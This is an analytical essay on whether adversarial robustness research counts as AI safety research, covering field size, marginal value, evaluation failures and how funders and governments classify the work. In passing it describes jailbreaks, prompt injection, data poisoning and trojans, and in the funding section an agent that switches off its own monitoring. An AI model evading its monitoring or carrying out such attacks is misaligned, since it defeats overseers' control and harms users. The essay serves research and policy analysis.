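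For self-driving cars, work on rare situations is both safety engineering and product development, and the public benefits from the added safety only once the cars are on the road. This weakens the assumption that work stops being safety research once it speeds up deployment. The argument doesn't apply when a company releases a car before it is safer than human drivers, as Uber's tests showed.

### Where the comparison with general AI breaks down

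Road hazards usually arise independently of a car's weaknesses. Floods don't become more common because Waymo handles them badly, whereas someone who finds a successful jailbreak will use it again and tell others. Some people do attack self-driving cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. But crash rates mostly measure ordinary traffic, so Waymo's success is weak evidence of whether an AI agent could withstand people trying to hijack it.

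Regulators also have more control over cars than over general AI models. US companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. NHTSA can press for recalls, and California can take away a permit. Reporting rules for general AI models mostly cover serious incidents, so there is no similar record of small failures that could be used to estimate a failure rate. Even for cars, IIHS thinks the present system can't adequately monitor a large expansion, because companies don't have to report their mileage.

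Crashes are also unusually visible, because they happen at a known time and place, often with witnesses. Decades of police records show how often people crash. If a chatbot gives thousands of users slightly bad medical advice, people may never connect the resulting harm to the chatbot, and there is no obvious human error rate to compare with the chatbot's. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco led companies to stop, but harm that nobody notices may not prompt the same response.

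Finally, a robotaxi's task stays much the same as the car becomes more reliable. It still carries a few people along a road, and the damage one car can do is limited, although a software fault can affect a whole fleet. Customers may trust an AI agent with more as it improves, so its failure rate on earlier, simpler work would be a poor guide to the harm it could do later.

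## What another safety researcher adds to a crowded field

Robustness research could count as safety research and still be a poor choice for the next person who wants to make AI safer, because so many people already work on it. Designing better brakes is road safety work, for example, but one more engineer on a large brake team may save fewer lives than the first person to study a dangerous junction.

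### The size of the field

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples. He put its length at more than 1,000 papers in a reading guide last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). It had reached 10,000 by October 2024, according to *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), and 13,697 when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to find new papers. By September 2026 the group had added 2,806 more, including 226 from August, or about seven a day.

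Papers aren't people, and the list covers attacks as well as defences. It also leaves out most work on distribution shift. For a comparison with other safety topics, Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citations and estimated how many in each group were on topic. Applying their estimates to their counts gives these figures:

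| Topic | Papers in the groups | Probably on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | About 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | About 4,200 |
| Reward learning (inferring what people want) | 4,039 | About 2,900 |

About 72% of the robustness papers came from a single group that dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya didn't search for "distributional shift", because researchers in many parts of machine learning use the term, so their count mostly measures work on attacks.

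*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, interpretability had 657 papers and adversarial robustness had 298. However, the post counts red-teaming (286 papers) and safeguards (199) separately. Together with adversarial robustness, they make up a third of all the safety papers, more than interpretability. Only nine papers were about control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. Much safety work never appears at these conferences, so the gap between control and the larger topics may be smaller than these counts suggest.

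This field is crowded only by the standards of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023, even under a very broad definition.

### A simple model of marginal value

Suppose that progress P in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers N:

P = k ln N

One more researcher adds about k/N to a field of N people, where k stands for how important and how tractable the field's problems are. If k is the same in both fields, a researcher adds 1/100 as much to a field of 3,000 people as to a field of 30. For the researcher to add as much to the larger field, its k would have to be 100 times as large.

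A newcomer can add more by working on a problem that few others work on. Suppose 15 of the 3,000 researchers work on a problem that accounts for 5% of the field's k, and treat that problem as a small field of its own. A newcomer to it adds about 0.05k/15, or k/300, which is ten times as much as an average newcomer. In general, a problem is a better choice than the field as a whole if its share of the value is greater than its share of the researchers. In this example, any share of the value above 0.5% would be enough.

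The logarithm is an assumption that fails in several situations. The first few people in a new field may achieve little until they have shared tests and methods, so returns can rise before they fall. Researchers also differ, and one unusually good idea may be worth more than a hundred ordinary papers. If a small field is about to grow quickly, a newcomer adds less than its present size suggests, because others would soon have done the same work.

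Progress may also be limited more by computing power than by the number of researchers. Carlini's list of papers grew about tenfold between late 2019 and late 2024, while the best robust accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 test rose from about 66% in 2020 to 74% in 2024. If the extra papers had produced that gain, and returns were logarithmic, another 8 points would take about 100,000 papers. But the 2024 record relied on synthetic images and computation that another researcher with a small budget couldn't have supplied. Gleave similarly said that scaling up adversarial training for language models would take more computing power than a non-profit like his could muster.

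### How people have rated robustness

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and Woodside gave each research area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. These are some of their 2022 ratings:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
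| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power-averseness (not seeking more power than a task needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adversarial robustness gets the top score for importance and the bottom score for neglectedness. Transparency scores no higher on either and lower on tractability, so these ratings give no reason to leave robustness for interpretability. The conference counts suggest that interpretability has become even more crowded since those ratings.

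Hendrycks and Woodside added that parts of adversarial robustness were neglected. Academics rarely studied large systems because they lacked the computing power. Few people worked on long-term threat models, in which defenders don't know the type of attack in advance and the attacker has a large budget.

O'Gara, who argued that robustness research would help prevent misuse, thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the work done by safety-focused researchers. He worried that they were concentrating on a few topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, which couldn't absorb the many newcomers he expected. He wanted courses and research agendas to include robustness so that some of the newcomers would have useful work to do.

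In the logarithmic model, his figure depends on each topic's k and on how many people already work on it. Moving someone to another topic helps whenever k/N is higher there, so the best division gives each topic a share of people equal to its share of the total k. If robustness has 10% of the total k, it should have 10% of the people, or 1,000 in a safety field of 10,000. But N includes everyone who works on a topic, whatever their motives, and robustness, with more than 200 new papers a month, may well have 1,000 people already. If it does, the best division assigns no safety-motivated people to it.

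O'Gara's figure is easier to defend if outsiders mostly work on the wrong parts of the problem. He gave this as a reason, saying some work by safety-minded researchers had been valuable because it attracted others and refocused them on more useful subproblems.

### Has all this work produced progress?

Carlini's talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, was bleak. He demonstrated an attack on a defence that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. The model was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When he ran the developers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

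He did not find the best work very encouraging either. In 2020, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was rising steadily enough to project about 90% by the time of his talk, but it had levelled off instead. He advised his audience to choose alignment problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

Bad testing is an old problem in this field. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says other researchers quickly found that most proposed defences had been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that the attacks that revealed these flaws were often standard ones that already existed when the defences came out. Many of those papers therefore added little, and some may have set the field back by making a weak method look promising. The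 logarithmic model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes every extra researcher helps at least slightly.

In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that the move to language models has made matters worse. They cite Gilmer and others (2018) to argue that resisting small pixel changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a model might do so and still fail when someone rotates the photograph. The limit on pixel changes did at least let researchers compare defences on equal terms. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, and it isn't clear which ones should count. For instance, an attacker can get a chatbot to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, but this reveals no new weakness.

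Measuring success is harder too. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss every harmful answer that the judge misses. Rando and colleagues also note that people still find more serious jailbreaks than automated methods do. Carlini said in his talk that he could check an image defence in two days, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

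Schwinn and colleagues give an example of a check that no longer works. If an attacker may change an image without limit, any defence should fail, because the attacker can simply replace the picture. If a defence survives, the test must be faulty. With chatbots, even unlimited attacks often fail unless people put in considerable effort, so researchers can't tell whether a defence survived because it is good or because the attack is bad.

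Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to tackle simpler, measurable problems. They suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, using open models that others can study, and ranking defences on public leaderboards. This would make results easier to trust, but it could repeat an earlier mistake. Defending against small pixel changes was also a simple, measurable problem, and after thousands of papers it is still unsolved and only loosely connected to the attacks that worry safety researchers.

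These critiques are compatible with some progress. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers became cheaper and refused fewer harmless requests, though the evidence that they became harder to break was weaker, as Rando and colleagues would expect. Their argument suggests that writing another defence paper is a poor use of a career but that better testing is valuable, since one person who shows that a popular defence fails can save many others from building on it.

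### Can safety researchers redirect the field?

If safety-motivated people can change what others work on, their influence may matter more than their own results. In the earlier example, suppose someone persuades 30 of the 3,000 researchers to join the 15 on the neglected problem. Even after subtracting what those 30 would have done elsewhere, this adds about 14 times as much as if that person had joined the 15 instead.

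A few people can set a field's direction. Toner and Acharya found that the two most cited robustness papers were the 2014 and 2015 papers that introduced adversarial examples, and that publications rose sharply around 2017. But they suspect that the topic's prestige led researchers to neglect related problems. People took up a problem that was easy to state and test, whether or not it was the most important one.

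The evidence that safety researchers have since redirected the field is mixed. The clearest change is the shift to language models. Waseda University's list for August 2026 includes papers on jailbreaks, on prompt injection against robots and on agents that attack one another, alongside camouflage clothing that hides people from detectors. However, chatbots had become popular products by then, so many researchers would probably have moved anyway. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the forum post tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Safety researchers may have persuaded thousands of others to join them, but these figures would look the same if the others had come for their own reasons.

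Work on attacks that developers haven't foreseen has been less successful. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside reported the criticism that the main field ignored such attacks, and the best-known CIFAR-10 ranking still uses a fixed limit on pixel changes. Safety groups have done some of this work themselves. For example, Gleave described tests in his talk that moved attack strings to unfamiliar positions in a text.

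Safety-minded groups seem to have had more influence on realistic threat models. Redwood's injury-filter project, Anthropic's jailbreak rewards and the public competitions to hijack AI agents all used attacks much more realistic than small pixel changes. But these tests are expensive and hard to repeat, especially when a company can change its model without telling anyone, so they go against much of what Schwinn and colleagues recommend.

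### Work that companies will do anyway

Critch expected industry to do most of the work on distribution shift, and companies now also have commercial reasons to work on attacks such as prompt injection. Arb Research's survey of safety work lists a robustness team among one AI laboratory's safety teams. Even some of the field's critics have moved into industry. Carlini and Rando both list Anthropic as their affiliation on the paper about the field's lack of progress.

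Authors from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the conference safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. These figures cover every safety topic, and companies publish only part of what they do, so the figures don't show whether companies now do most robustness research.

The involvement of leading AI companies changes what a newcomer can add. Someone who joins one gets computing power, access to unreleased models and a chance to improve a product that millions of people use. But if the company would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, the newcomer adds only the difference between their work and what that person would have done. A researcher outside these companies has fewer resources but can choose problems that companies have little reason to solve.

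One such problem is how to protect models that anyone can download. Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive further training, which a company that runs its models on its own servers has little need for. But Rando and colleagues point out that attackers can change a downloaded model as well as its input, and that many of the proposed defences have been broken. The problem is neglected, but an extra researcher might make little progress on it.

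Independent testing looks more promising. A company has an interest in reporting that its safeguards work, and outsiders who break them provide evidence that the company might not publish. But they need enough access to know which version they are testing, and the company decides whether to give it.

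## How funders and governments have classified the research

Robustness researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on grants, so it matters to them how funders classify their work. Philanthropists have funded robustness research to reduce risks from advanced AI, while government agencies have classed it as safety, cybersecurity or national defence, depending on the programme. None of the programmes described here uses the label "capabilities research", but one of the newest supports robustness partly to get AI into use sooner, which is the effect that worries Critch.

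### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-making organisation that recommends grants for the private foundation Good Ventures to make. Around 2021, it recommended at least seven three-year grants for robustness research, all from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes the purpose of one grant as research on adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation "as a means to improve AI safety". The other six have the same stated purpose, but without out-of-distribution generalisation.

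| Recipient | Grant | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt, University of Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, University of Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
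| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These Open Philanthropy grants total about $3.7 million. Mądry and Tsipras had studied how adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, but Xie had led the AdvProp project, which used it to raise accuracy. So Open Philanthropy applied the safety label based on what it hoped the research would achieve, not on whether a recipient's earlier methods had made models more capable.

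Some of this support continued. Open Philanthropy later recommended $114,000 for two graduate students in Xie's laboratory. It also recommended $343,235 for Aditi Raghunathan's work on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon and gave $45,000 to a project on latent adversarial training for language models, a method that attacks the numbers inside a model instead of the text it reads.

### What the 2025 call left out

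Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. Its list of 21 research areas began with a group of five called "adversarial machine learning". In this work, one team tries to make an AI system follow a safety rule very reliably and another looks for cases where it doesn't. Four of the five areas were among Open Philanthropy's favourites.

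Much of the robustness research Open Philanthropy had supported earlier wouldn't have met its new criteria. In its guide to the research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) said that projects on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment should study "competent" violations, in which a model skilfully pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. An agent that works through several steps to switch off its own monitoring would count, but one that deletes the wrong file because it misread an instruction would not. Open Philanthropy excluded such mistakes because it expected them to disappear as developers made models more capable.

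This is close to Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, and the guide cites a similar lesson Redwood drew from its injury filter. The underlying forecast is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, since accuracy on natural distribution shifts often rises with general accuracy. It is more doubtful for mistakes an attacker can provoke, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Open Philanthropy also preferred research on inputs that accidentally lead a model to misbehave, which it called safety, to research on inputs meant to cause misbehavior, which it called security. It gave lower priority to research on rules that appear only in a prompt, which includes most prompt injection research, because it wanted to know how well developers could train rules into a model.

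Open Philanthropy also favoured work on alternatives to adversarial training. Its guide says that adversarial training of language models generalises poorly to new attacks and degrades general capabilities. Open Philanthropy treated this degradation as a defect, though someone worried about capabilities externalities might find it reassuring. Howe and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is avoidable, at least in simple classification. Proposals in this area had to improve a single model's worst behaviour without relying on filters or monitors around it, so Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy did hope to fund some work on monitors under another heading.

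### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme for safe machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million from its budget for risks from advanced AI. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) counted robustness, resilience to tail risks and safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings as forms of safety. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years if they included experiments on an actual system.

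NSF's safety programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This rule resembles the *X-Risk Analysis* test because it required a project to do more for safety than general progress would. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Open Philanthropy paid a quarter of the programme's cost, although it had previously funded adversarial robustness as safety research.

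The exclusion probably reflects how NSF divides its budget more than any view about whether attacks are dangerous, since the agency funds such work elsewhere. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) reports that NSF's cybersecurity programme for research computing gave $896,000 that year to a three-year project on poisoned datasets and tampered models. The project will red-team scientific AI systems and train students to spot manipulated data. Its leader, Anita Nikolich, worries that a compromised model could give scientists plausible but subtly wrong answers, which many people would call a safety problem.

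The first round of safety awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to NSF. Researchers at Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley planned to test how machine learning in power systems performs during rare events. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison worked on detecting data unlike a model's training data. Researchers on the University of Virginia's CRASH project aimed to find rare but realistic scenes in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software so that the failures don't recur.

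CRASH uses an adversarial search to find those scenes, although defence against adversaries was out of scope. Its scenarios don't require anyone to intend a crash, so the project counts as accident prevention. It could also help a company remove its safety drivers sooner. NSF's rule against accuracy gains wouldn't exclude the project for this, because the rule concerns how a project improves safety, not whether it speeds up release.

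### Robustness as military defence

DARPA, the US military's research agency, created a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to defend machine-learning systems against attackers. In announcing it, DARPA (2019) described a self-driving car that misread an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge". Intel led one of the teams with Georgia Tech and presented its four-year, multimillion-dollar project as cybersecurity, so the same research could evidently be classified as either safety or cybersecurity.

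GARD's researchers were to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing ones worked only against particular attacks, and to test the new defences in realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* lists the tools they made public, including a platform for repeatable tests, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, and a dataset of photographs containing physical patches that fool object detectors. DARPA (2021) said it was releasing such tools to encourage more robust defences. Researchers had often tested their own defences badly, so these tools may have been as useful as any new defence.

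A later programme looks for weaknesses in military systems. DARPA's *SABER* describes a planned red team that would attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. It notes that a lot of earlier work dealt with natural distribution shift, but nobody had shown how well deliberate attacks would work on a battlefield. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, meaning systems that classify or detect things, and excludes language models. BAE Systems received one contract, worth $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

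### AI Forge

In 2026 DARPA and NSF started a joint programme for university research, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges in three areas: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The five robustness challenges are:

1. Make models resilient to poisoned training data, even when nobody can find the poisoned files.
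2. Defend systems against attackers, including other AI systems, that learn from each attempt.
3. Keep groups of AI agents working properly when an attacker has taken over some of them.
4. Protect models that go on learning from new data after release.
5. Develop tests of robustness that officials can rely on when they certify a system.

Distribution shift is mostly classified under control. The first challenge in that category includes models that go wrong in new situations because of the goals they learned. NSF excluded adversarial robustness from its safety programme but is now supporting it in AI Forge.

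DARPA says that industry isn't concentrating on these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, whereas Critch expects companies to do most robustness research anyway. DARPA's claim seems plausible for resistance to a foreign government that has taken over part of a military network, but much less so for prompt injection, which hurts paying customers.

Yet DARPA also hypothesises that research in these three areas will help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Erwin Gianchandani, an NSF official, said the programme would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". He may only have meant that the government would be able to do more with AI, which isn't the same as raising general capabilities in Hendrycks's sense. But the programme's supporters openly hope for earlier deployment, which critics of robustness research fear.

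The two claims are compatible, since research that companies would otherwise neglect can have a larger effect on both safety and deployment. In its challenge on continual learning, DARPA acknowledges that an attacker could corrupt a model through the data it learns from after release, but holds that the military benefits outweigh the risks. A successful defence would make such models safer to use and so remove a reason not to deploy them.

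It is too early to say which effect will be larger. By late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

### American guidance and European law

Standards bodies and legislators classify properties of AI systems, not research projects. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. It puts robustness, the ability to keep performing well in varied circumstances, under "valid and reliable", and puts adversarial examples and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". The "safe" category covers danger to life, health, property or the environment.

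Under NIST's headings, a hospital that buys a model for finding tumours might treat its accuracy on images from a new scanner as a question of reliability, and whether someone could tamper with the images as a question of security. The effect of the model's errors on patients would be a question of safety. Separating these questions helps an organisation decide who is responsible for each check. It could also leave a gap if the reliability team assumes that the security team has tested an unusual input, and the security team ignores it because nobody sent it deliberately.

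Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act combines accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components. Providers will have to achieve an appropriate level of all three throughout a system's life, so high accuracy on ordinary inputs wouldn't excuse a system that is easy to attack. They will also have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The robustness provisions cover errors and faults, and list backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible measures. The cybersecurity provisions cover poisoned data and adversarial examples.

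Neither document settles whether robustness research is safety research. NIST puts robustness closer to ordinary performance than to safety, but also says a robust system should limit harm to people when it operates in unexpected conditions. The EU groups robustness with accuracy because a product needs both before it can be sold. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for robustness, even when a failure would mainly hurt outsiders.

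### Institutes that changed their names

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. That June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on standards, national security and American competitiveness.

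Adversarial robustness fits the institutes' new names at least as well as the old ones, and both governments have kept working on attacks since dropping the word "safety". The British institute has continued to look for jailbreaks, including in Fable 5, and supported the public competitions to attack AI agents. CAISI is helping to run AI Forge. A security institute has less reason to fund research on rare accidents that involve no attacker, so the change could matter more for that research.

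### Did the labels change what was funded?

The scope of each programme is a better guide to what it funded than the heading it used:

| Programme | Defence against attackers | Rare situations with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GARD, 2019 | Yes | Not the aim |
| Open Philanthropy's grants, around 2021 | Yes | In at least one grant |
| NSF's safety programme, 2023 | No | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 | Mainly for competent violations | Mainly for competent violations |
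| SABER, 2025 | Yes, by testing military systems | Not the aim |
| AI Forge, 2026 | Yes | Partly, under control |

Suppose a researcher wants to stop stickers on road signs from fooling a self-driving car. The project would have suited GARD and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. NSF's safety programme would have rejected it, though it might have accepted a project on signs covered in snow. Neither project would have fit the 2025 call well, because a car that misreads a sign isn't competently pursuing a forbidden goal.

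Most of these differences follow from each body's mandate. DARPA looks for threats to military systems, and NSF has a separate budget for cybersecurity. Two of the rules do reflect a view about capabilities. NSF won't fund safety gains that come mainly from ordinary accuracy, and Open Philanthropy expects more capable models to stop making incompetent mistakes. Open Philanthropy kept robustness under the heading of risks from advanced AI, but it considerably changed what it looked for.

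NSF's exclusion is the clearest case of a classification affecting what a programme could fund. Its effect on the whole field is much less certain, because a researcher with a good defence against attacks could apply to a cybersecurity programme or to DARPA. Measuring that effect would require finding out how many excluded researchers got money elsewhere, and whether they had to change their projects to get it.
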